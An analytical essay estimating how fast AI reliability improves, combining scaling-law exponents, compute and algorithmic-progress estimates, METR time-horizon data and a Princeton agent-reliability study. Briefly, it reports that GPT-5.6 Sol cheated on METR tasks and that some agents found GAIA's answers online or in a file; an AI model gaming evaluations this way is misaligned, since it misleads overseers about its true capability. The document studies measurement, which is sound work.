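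A new stage of training can temporarily make total training compute grow faster. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 10. If pre-training triples the next year and reinforcement learning grows tenfold, the total rises from 110 to 400, or 3.6-fold. Once the two stages are of similar size, reinforcement learning can't keep growing tenfold a year without raising the cost of the whole run.

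Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. Research had a larger share the year before, so research compute grew more slowly than the total. If the research share fell from, say, 65% to 50% while the total grew 4.5-fold, research compute grew only 3.5-fold.

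The right g depends on how researchers measured α. The middle value of 0.154 comes from the Chinchilla experiments, which compared separate models by the compute used to pre-train each one. The matching g is therefore the growth of pre-training compute in a single run, and the fivefold trend is the closest available figure. Company totals and chip sales help show whether that trend can last, but neither should be used as g.

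Experiments don't belong in training compute either. They lead to better methods, which the calculation already counts as algorithmic progress, so adding their compute would count the same gains twice. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because adding its operations to those of pre-training requires assuming that both reduce errors with the same exponent, which the Chinchilla experiments did not test. A forecaster can make that assumption and include reinforcement learning in training compute, or treat it as an improvement in methods, but should not do both.

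### How runs can outgrow the chip supply

The largest runs have been growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold. This is possible because a run uses only a small part of the world's chips, for only part of the year. Its compute can grow through a larger stock of chips, a larger share of that stock or a longer run. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and runs lengthen 1.4-fold, then

5 = 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.43

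and the last factor is how much the run's share of the world's chips must grow each year.

A share that grows 1.43-fold a year doubles about every two years. Starting from 2% of the world's chips, it would reach 4% after two years, 20% after six and a half, and 100% after eleven. If training runs stopped getting longer, which Epoch AI expects to happen around 2027, the share would have to double every year and would reach 100% in less than six years. Developers would reach a practical limit sooner, because they also need chips for experiments and for their users, and other companies want chips too.

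Leading developers have expanded faster than the industry because they started with a modest share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can still rent capacity that others now use and move chips from other work to training. Once the largest runs stop gaining share and stop getting longer, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip stock, apart from small gains in how efficiently the chips run. If chip sales keep growing at the current rate, g would then fall from 5 to about 2.5.

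## Nines per year if compute and algorithms keep their pace

Suppose first that training methods stop improving and developers only add compute. Epoch AI reports that compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, with the middle exponent, α = 0.154, the formula gives 0.154 × 0.699, or about 0.11 nines a year, which is one nine every 9.3 years. With α = 0.05 a nine takes 29 years, and with α = 0.35 it takes 4.1. At the middle exponent, a nine takes 10.8 years if compute grows fourfold a year and 8.3 years if it grows sixfold.

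More compute alone therefore improves reliability slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would give the most compute-intensive models roughly 3,000 times more training compute. At the middle exponent, this would add about half a nine, so a model that fails one task in 100 would fail one in 340.

### Effective compute

Methods do improve, and effective compute counts that improvement as if it were extra training compute. If a new training recipe needs only a third as much compute for the same performance, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26. If training compute grows g-fold a year and efficiency a-fold, effective compute grows by g × a, and the formula becomes

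nines per year = α × (log10 g + log10 a)

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At α = 0.154, this adds about 0.18 nines a year, or one nine every 5.5 years. About 60% of the gain comes from compute and the rest from more efficient algorithms.

The formula treats compute and methods as interchangeable, but sometimes they aren't. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model becomes capable at low cost only because someone has already trained the large one, so distillation makes it cheaper to match the best model but doesn't improve the best model itself.

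### How fast methods improve

The usual baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that it could bias the result in either direction.

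In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how far extra compute alone raises a model on that scale. They attributed the rest of the frontier's yearly gain to better methods and converted it into an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from 1-fold to 50-fold across the three families. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also compared models within families, but measured capability by the length of software task a model can complete. They estimated an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year.

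A simpler method is to pick a capability level and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. This gives the highest figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year. Each trend line rests on few models, so the results are noisy. For example, Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year.

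Controlled experiments give much lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained models on up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the six years, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would suggest.

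In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach analysed a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. He found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant, and about 2.2-fold after a rough allowance for better data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small training runs to 2023 budgets and estimated a gain of 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

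These experiments leave out most of post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, though he admits the evidence is poor. That rate would mean a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3. He doubts that changes in model design alone could explain so much, and thinks better data accounts for a large part of it.

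| Estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Years per nine (α = 0.154, fivefold compute growth) |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small training runs | 1.57-fold | 7.3 |
| Gundlach, training contest, fixed data | 1.6-fold | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 2.1-fold | 6.4 |
| 2024 baseline | 3-fold | 5.5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, model families | 3.5-fold | 5.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.4 |
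| Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10-fold | 3.8 |
| MIRI, least compute per capability level | 16- to 60-fold | 3.4 to 2.6 |

The highest estimate is nearly 40 times the lowest, but it shortens the wait for a nine by less than a factor of three, because the formula uses the logarithms of both efficiency and compute.

### Why falling prices are a poor substitute

Prices are easier to observe than training compute. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has dropped 13-fold a year since 2023. This is the cost of running a model, whereas the formula is based on the compute used to train one. Using 13 as the efficiency gain anyway would give a nine every 3.6 years.

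Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices for a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then tries to remove both effects by comparing only open models, to control for competition, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall, attributed to algorithms, is about threefold a year.

The agreement with the 2024 baseline is largely a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the baseline measures training efficiency, whereas the threefold figure measures the efficiency of running models and comes mostly from distillation. A developer can spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run. Its price would then fall while the training compute used to reach a given score rose.

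The result also depends heavily on the chosen score. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in under 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to about 0.04 cents. This 750-fold drop made an existing level of performance cheaper, but it isn't evidence that any model could reach 99.9%.

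### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important efficiency gains of the past decade grew with scale, whereas the estimates so far assume the same multiplier for small and large training runs. They trained small versions of the Transformer, which underlies current language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. Reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

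The two exponents determine how quickly this advantage grows. Setting the two power laws equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

advantage = constant × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = constant × C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage, even if nobody invents anything new.

At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated advantage is 352-fold. The better balance between model size and data introduced by the Chinchilla experiments contributes another factor of 3.7, and also matters more in larger runs. All the other improvements counted contribute a combined factor of only 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

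The total is uncertain because the experiments stopped several orders of magnitude below the 2023 budgets. Widening the gap between the two exponents by a quarter raises the total from 3,360-fold to about 36,000-fold, and narrowing it by a quarter lowers the total to 485-fold. The scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in either case.

If they are right, the 15-fold growth in effective compute counts part of the gain twice. The exponent of 0.154 already describes Transformers with a good balance of model size and data. An efficiency trend that starts in 2012 includes the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, which doesn't improve today's Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with ever-larger Transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs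 but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

A rate measured among recent Transformers at a fixed scale fits α = 0.154 better. Gundlach's rates of 1.6-fold and 2.2-fold a year would mean 7.2 and 6.2 years per nine. But those rates omit post-training, which has driven much of the recent progress. Threefold a year therefore remains a reasonable central assumption, although the historical argument for it is weaker than it looks.

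A method that raises α, making the curve steeper, eventually gains more nines than one that saves a fixed proportion of compute. Suppose one developer finds a way to cut compute needs tenfold at every scale. With α at 0.154, this developer gains 0.154 nines at once, as much as 1.4 years of compute growth would bring, and then 0.108 nines a year. A second developer finds a method that raises α by 39%, as the move from LSTMs to Transformers did, to 0.214. This developer gains nothing at first but then adds about 0.15 nines a year. The second developer overtakes the first in less than four years, and after ten years has gained 1.5 nines, compared with 1.2 for the first.

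It is unclear whether α is still rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that four changes to the Transformer since 2017 raised its exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs kept growing with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. It also cites evidence that filtering out low-quality data helps small runs but hurts sufficiently large ones, which would flatten the curve.

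Measurement differences are at least as large as these effects. The exponents of 0.093 and 0.154 both describe Transformers, but they come from experiments with different training data and different ways of splitting text into tokens. The second is 66% higher, a bigger gap than the one between Transformers and LSTMs.

### Years per nine for different inputs

The table applies the formula to a range of exponents and growth rates. Every column assumes fivefold growth in training compute, multiplied by a different rate of algorithmic progress.

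| α | 5-fold (compute only) | 8-fold (methods 1.6-fold) | 15-fold (methods 3-fold) | 30-fold (methods 6-fold) | 50-fold (methods 10-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28.6 | 22.1 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.093 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.154 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.35 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The extremes, 28.6 and 1.7 years, are less likely than the table suggests, because the two inputs probably aren't independent. Ho and colleagues measured how much capability improved beyond what extra compute explained, then calculated how much compute would have produced the same improvement. The more weakly capability responds to compute, the larger that amount is. The weak response in the Llama 3.1 family implied a 20-fold efficiency gain a year, while the stronger response in Llama 2 implied a 4-fold gain. If a weak response also means a low exponent α, then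 low exponents go with fast algorithmic progress and high exponents with slow progress. Both combinations give results nearer the middle of the table.

### A worked case to the end of 2030

If power, chips and money allow the largest training run to grow from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 to 2 × 10^29 at the end of 2030, training compute would increase 400-fold, or by 2.60 orders of magnitude. At α = 0.154, that would add 0.154 × 2.60, or about 0.4 nines. A system that succeeded on 99% of a fixed set of tasks would then succeed on about 99.6%, failing about 4 tasks per thousand instead of 10.

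A 400-fold increase over those five and a half years is only about threefold a year. If the fivefold trend held throughout, the largest run would use about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, or 6,400 times as much as Grok 4. In either case, threefold annual progress in methods would multiply effective compute by another factor of 400.

| Largest run at the end of 2030 | Progress in methods | Growth in effective compute | Nines gained | Success rate, starting from 99% |
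|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | None | 400-fold | 0.40 | 99.60% |
| 3 × 10^30 FLOP | None | 6,400-fold | 0.59 | 99.74% |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 3-fold a year | 160,000-fold | 0.80 | 99.84% |
| 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 3-fold a year | 2.6 million-fold | 0.99 | 99.90% |

If both trends continue, the system gains almost exactly one nine by the end of 2030. Without progress in methods, the larger run uses 16 times as much compute as the smaller one but has only 1.4 fewer failures per thousand tasks.

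The answer depends most on α. In the first row of the table, an α of 0.05 would give a success rate of 99.26%, or 7.4 failures per thousand tasks, and an α of 0.35 would give 99.88%, or 1.2 failures per thousand. The number of nines gained per year differs by a factor of seven over that range. It differs by a factor of 2.4 over Ho's interval for algorithmic progress, 2- to 50-fold a year, when training compute grows fivefold a year. Over the 4- to 6-fold interval for training compute, it differs by only 16% when methods improve threefold a year.

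This ranking assumes that the full range of α is plausible. If we use only the exponents 0.093 and 0.154, both measured on Transformer loss, the uncertainty from α is 1.7-fold, and algorithmic progress becomes the larger unknown.

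## What measured progress says about the projected rate

With the middle exponent, α = 0.154, and effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the formula gives 0.18 nines a year. The most direct test of this rate would be to give the same tasks to each year's best model and count the failures, but testers keep moving on to harder tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known record of progress in AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. That record tracks the length of the tasks agents can complete.

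The projected gain of 0.18 nines a year would cut errors by about a third. If steps fail independently, the tasks AI can manage would get about 50% longer each year, doubling in length every 20 months. METR found that task length doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and has doubled about every four months since 2024.

### How METR measures time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks.

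METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

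Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knows the code would often be faster.

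### The latest values

The table uses values from METR's data file as of October 2026, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last two columns are calculated from the two horizons.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 0.83 |
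| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 0.80 |

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person that long, so the 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 is even wider, from 5.3 to 61 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

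Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. According to Metavert, the horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If error is inversely proportional to the horizon, the gap between the first and last figures is 1.4 nines, which is more than a year of progress at even the fastest rates derived below. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

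METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months.

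### How firm the doubling times are

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had dropped to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's fit for models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Horizons therefore grew about 3.3-fold a year at the long-run rate and about sevenfold a year at the recent rate.

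The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong user called ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong because of an untested bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, their fast times would make those tasks look too short and distort the trend.

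Part of the acceleration could come from the scale, which measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of this flat stretch during 2024, just when the trend steepened. But the scale can't explain the later part of the speed-up, when horizons went from 15–30 minutes in late 2024 to 4.9 hours in November 2025, which is three to four doublings in about a year.

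### From horizons to nines

Toby Ord offers the simplest way to turn horizons into error rates in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting minutes of human working time. Success then declines with length like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t/H)

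When a task is much shorter than the horizon, its error rate is about 0.69 × t/H, where t is the task's length and H is the horizon. Doubling the horizon therefore halves the error rate on a given short task, which adds 0.30 nines. A seven-month doubling time gives 1.7 doublings a year, or 0.52 nines. A four-month doubling time gives three doublings a year, or 0.90 nines. Adding one full nine would take 23 months at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one.

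METR's logistic curve gives slower rates. For short tasks its error rate is close to (t/H)^β, so doubling the horizon divides the error rate by 2^β instead of 2. The yearly rate becomes

nines per year = β × log10(yearly growth in the horizon)

This has the same form as the original formula, with the slope β in place of the error exponent and horizon growth in place of compute growth.

| Curve | Slope | Nines a year, 7-month doubling | Nines a year, 4-month doubling |
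|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Logistic, the other five models | 0.75–0.96 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Logistic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Opus 4.6 is the outlier, and 0.8 is a more typical slope. With that slope, the two doubling times give 0.41 and 0.72 nines a year. Every figure in the table is 1.7 to 5 times the central projection of 0.18.

All of these figures extrapolate a long way, because the most demanding level METR reports, the 80% horizon, corresponds to only 0.7 nines. At higher reliability, the two curves soon give very different horizons. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate puts the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes and the 99.9% horizon at about 1 minute. The logistic curve puts them at about 20 seconds and 0.4 seconds, and 0.4 seconds is too short for a software task. On a one-minute task, the predicted chance of failure is 0.1%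 with the constant rate and about 2% with the logistic curve. Fithian's flat stretch makes the extrapolation more doubtful, because a model's errors may barely fall as tasks shrink from 30 minutes to 2.

### What the gap between 50% and 80% reveals

The ratio between the two horizons tests Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate. If that assumption holds, the 50% horizon should be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every AI system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system when Ord wrote, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which he considered close enough given the noise. The six newer systems have ratios of 4.3 to 10.3. Ord's model predicts that Opus 4.6 fails 6.5% of 70-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 20%.

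Each ratio has a wide error range, but all seven lie on the same side of 3.1. They share many tasks, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. Still, success on METR's suite probably falls more gradually with task length than it would with a constant failure rate.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, and GPT-5's results suggest such a mixture. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon is then 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes, a ratio of 6.8. It fails 0.58% of the time on one-minute tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to the 50% horizon would underestimate this at 0.24%, and a logistic curve through both horizons would overestimate it at 1.6%.

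If this agent's failure rates on both kinds of task halve every four months, its error rate on one-minute tasks halves too, and it gains 0.9 nines a year even though the logistic slope is only 0.73. On this account, the logistic curve overstates current errors and understates progress. But if the agent keeps failing some tasks regardless of their length, the curve understates current errors and overstates progress, because longer horizons wouldn't reduce those failures.

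*Beyond pass@1*, the 2026 study of how errors build up over long tasks, found that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, which is the reverse of METR's pattern. Both findings could be true. Errors may compound within one kind of task while reliability across a varied suite still declines gradually, because models keep succeeding at the easy tasks at lengths where they already fail the hard ones.

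### Whether higher reliability keeps pace

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, but it expects them to follow a similar trend, based on the levels it can measure. Up to early 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. As Ord points out, horizons at every success level can grow by the same factor only if the curve of success rate against task length stretches sideways without otherwise changing shape. In that case the 99% horizon doubles just as often, but from a much shorter length.

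GPT-5 raised the records for the 50% and 80% horizons by the same 25%, although some observers have seen the 80% horizon as lagging. *tdko's Shortform* listed the model's results in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter took the 25 minutes as strong evidence against the forecast *AI 2027*, whose accelerating curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. The commenter was right about the forecast, as GPT-5.2 reached only 66 minutes in December.

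Since then, the 80% horizon has grown somewhat more slowly than the 50% horizon. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the early Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew about 18-fold and the 80% horizon about 12-fold, which is about 12% slower on a logarithmic scale, but METR changed its task suite in between. If the difference is real, the curve is becoming flatter, and horizons at 99% or 99.9% would be growing more slowly still.

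The writer Ramez Naam makes a much stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using figures for everyday work inside two developers from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google document on its Gemini 4 model. For September 2026, extrapolating METR's trend with a general capability index gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, the horizon for internal work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts.

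Naam's comparison is better evidence about levels than about growth, because four months is a short period for measuring a trend. Some real requests are also impossible for any system to complete, an objection Naam discusses in his essay, and a small share of them would greatly lower an 80% horizon. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Its horizons therefore poorly predict how often an agent will fail in an office, even if their growth rate is right.

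### A direct study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured reliability without inferring it from task length. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

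Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data and asked agents how confident they were. From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same
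- robustness to rewording, tool failures and format changes
- predictability, or whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm follows

The overall score averages the first three groups. The team left safety out because rare disasters would disappear in an average.

In the final results of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent scores 0.85 for reliability. Reliability scores rose slightly over time on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models estimated their average chance of success more accurately, but many still could not predict which tasks they would fail. Most handled broken tools well, but some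 did worse when an instruction was reworded.

The reliability score can stay flat while errors fall, because it isn't a count of nines. Outcome consistency for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The least accurate agent scores 0.80. The metric is more informative at high accuracy. An agent with three nines on every task would score 0.996, but the best result was 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that 14% to 20% of tasks had both successes and failures, so such an agent is far from three nines on these tasks.

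The accuracy figures allow a rough comparison with the projected rate. It is rough because the power law doesn't yet apply at such high error rates, and because the sample includes small, cheap models. The figures span 0.6 nines from worst to best, so the gain from the oldest to the newest model cannot exceed about 0.3 nines a year. That is at the bottom of the range from METR's data and compatible with the projection.

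Rabanser and colleagues compare their results with safety standards in older industries. The strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, which is five nines. US aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The best agent's 80% accuracy is 4.3 nines short of the industrial standard. Closing that gap would take about 24 years at 0.18 nines a year and about 5 years at 0.9. The Princeton team doubts that scaling alone will close it, because larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of solving a problem. The team calls for training and design aimed specifically at reliability.

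The study is limited to two benchmarks and one way of setting up agents for each. An early version of the consistency formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, and some agents had found GAIA's answers online or in a file. The study's final version fixes both problems, and the general pattern remained.

### How many runs it takes to verify five nines

Neither METR nor the Princeton team could have detected five nines if an agent had reached it. If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, a tester needs enough failure-free runs to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/p runs.

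| Claim | Error rate below | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two nines | 1% | 300 |
| Three nines | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Four nines | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Five nines | 0.001% | 300,000 |

These are minimums, and an agent that only just meets the standard would usually fail the test. To have a 90% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure, an agent needs a true error rate of about 3.5 in 10 million, or 6.5 nines. A larger test is fairer because it can allow a few failures. A million runs with at most four failures supports the same claim, and an agent with a true error rate of two in a million would pass about 95% of the time.

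METR's 1,000 or so runs could at best show an error rate below 0.3%, or 2.5 nines. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't help much, because many runs on a few tasks reveal little about other tasks. Testers need many different tasks, each with a correct answer key. To measure a 99% horizon, they also need very short tasks, which METR says are harder to design and time. Timing one person on each of 300,000 one-minute tasks would take 5,000 hours.

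Faulty tasks would also make the measurement inaccurate long before reliability reached five nines. The Princeton team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Companies with millions of users generate enough runs through normal use, but they still have to determine which runs failed. Automatic checks can do this with little effort in software or mathematics, but checking a legal memo or a research plan may take as much work as writing it.

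### Why measured rates exceed the projection

Faster algorithmic progress cannot explain the gap by itself. At α = 0.154, gaining 0.72 nines a year would require effective compute to grow about 47,000-fold a year. Fivefold growth in training compute and the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, 60-fold, together give only 300-fold a year. Either errors on METR's tasks fall much more steeply with effective compute than loss does, or converting horizons to nines overstates the gain.

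Reinforcement learning is the best-supported cause. It suits tasks that a program can check, as all of METR's original tasks are, whereas the loss-based α describes only pre-training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which covers the November 2026 update, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. Models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

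Progress did not jump when developers first scaled up reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had thought this might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. He estimated that progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, which looks more like a steady speedup than a one-time jump.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on software tasks, and this targeted training may make a model improve faster there than its general ability would suggest. The curve can be steep when training matches the test exactly, as with Chu and colleagues' image generators, which had an exponent of about 0.35. Naam's low figures for work inside OpenAI and Google fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that real work is messier. No public experiment separates the two explanations for frontier models.

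METR found similar exponential growth of horizons in other domains, although the horizons themselves differed greatly. But the number of nines gained each year also depends on the slope, which varies widely between tasks. In the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, the slope was only about 0.1. The manageable task length grew even faster than in METR's suite, but failure rates fell by the equivalent of only 0.11 to 0.14 nines a year. This is the most direct measurement of the quantity in the formula, and it is slightly below the central projection. However, the failure rate on these tasks was about 40%, so this measurement, like METR's horizons, doesn't test high reliability.

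Inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, probably contributes as well. A model that reasons at length or tries several approaches can be right more often than expected from its loss, and the formula includes only training compute. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the exponent tripled when only one of 10,000 attempts had to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable than others, though their accuracy improved more than their reliability. Neither result shows how much of METR's trend would remain if every model had used the same amount of computation per task.

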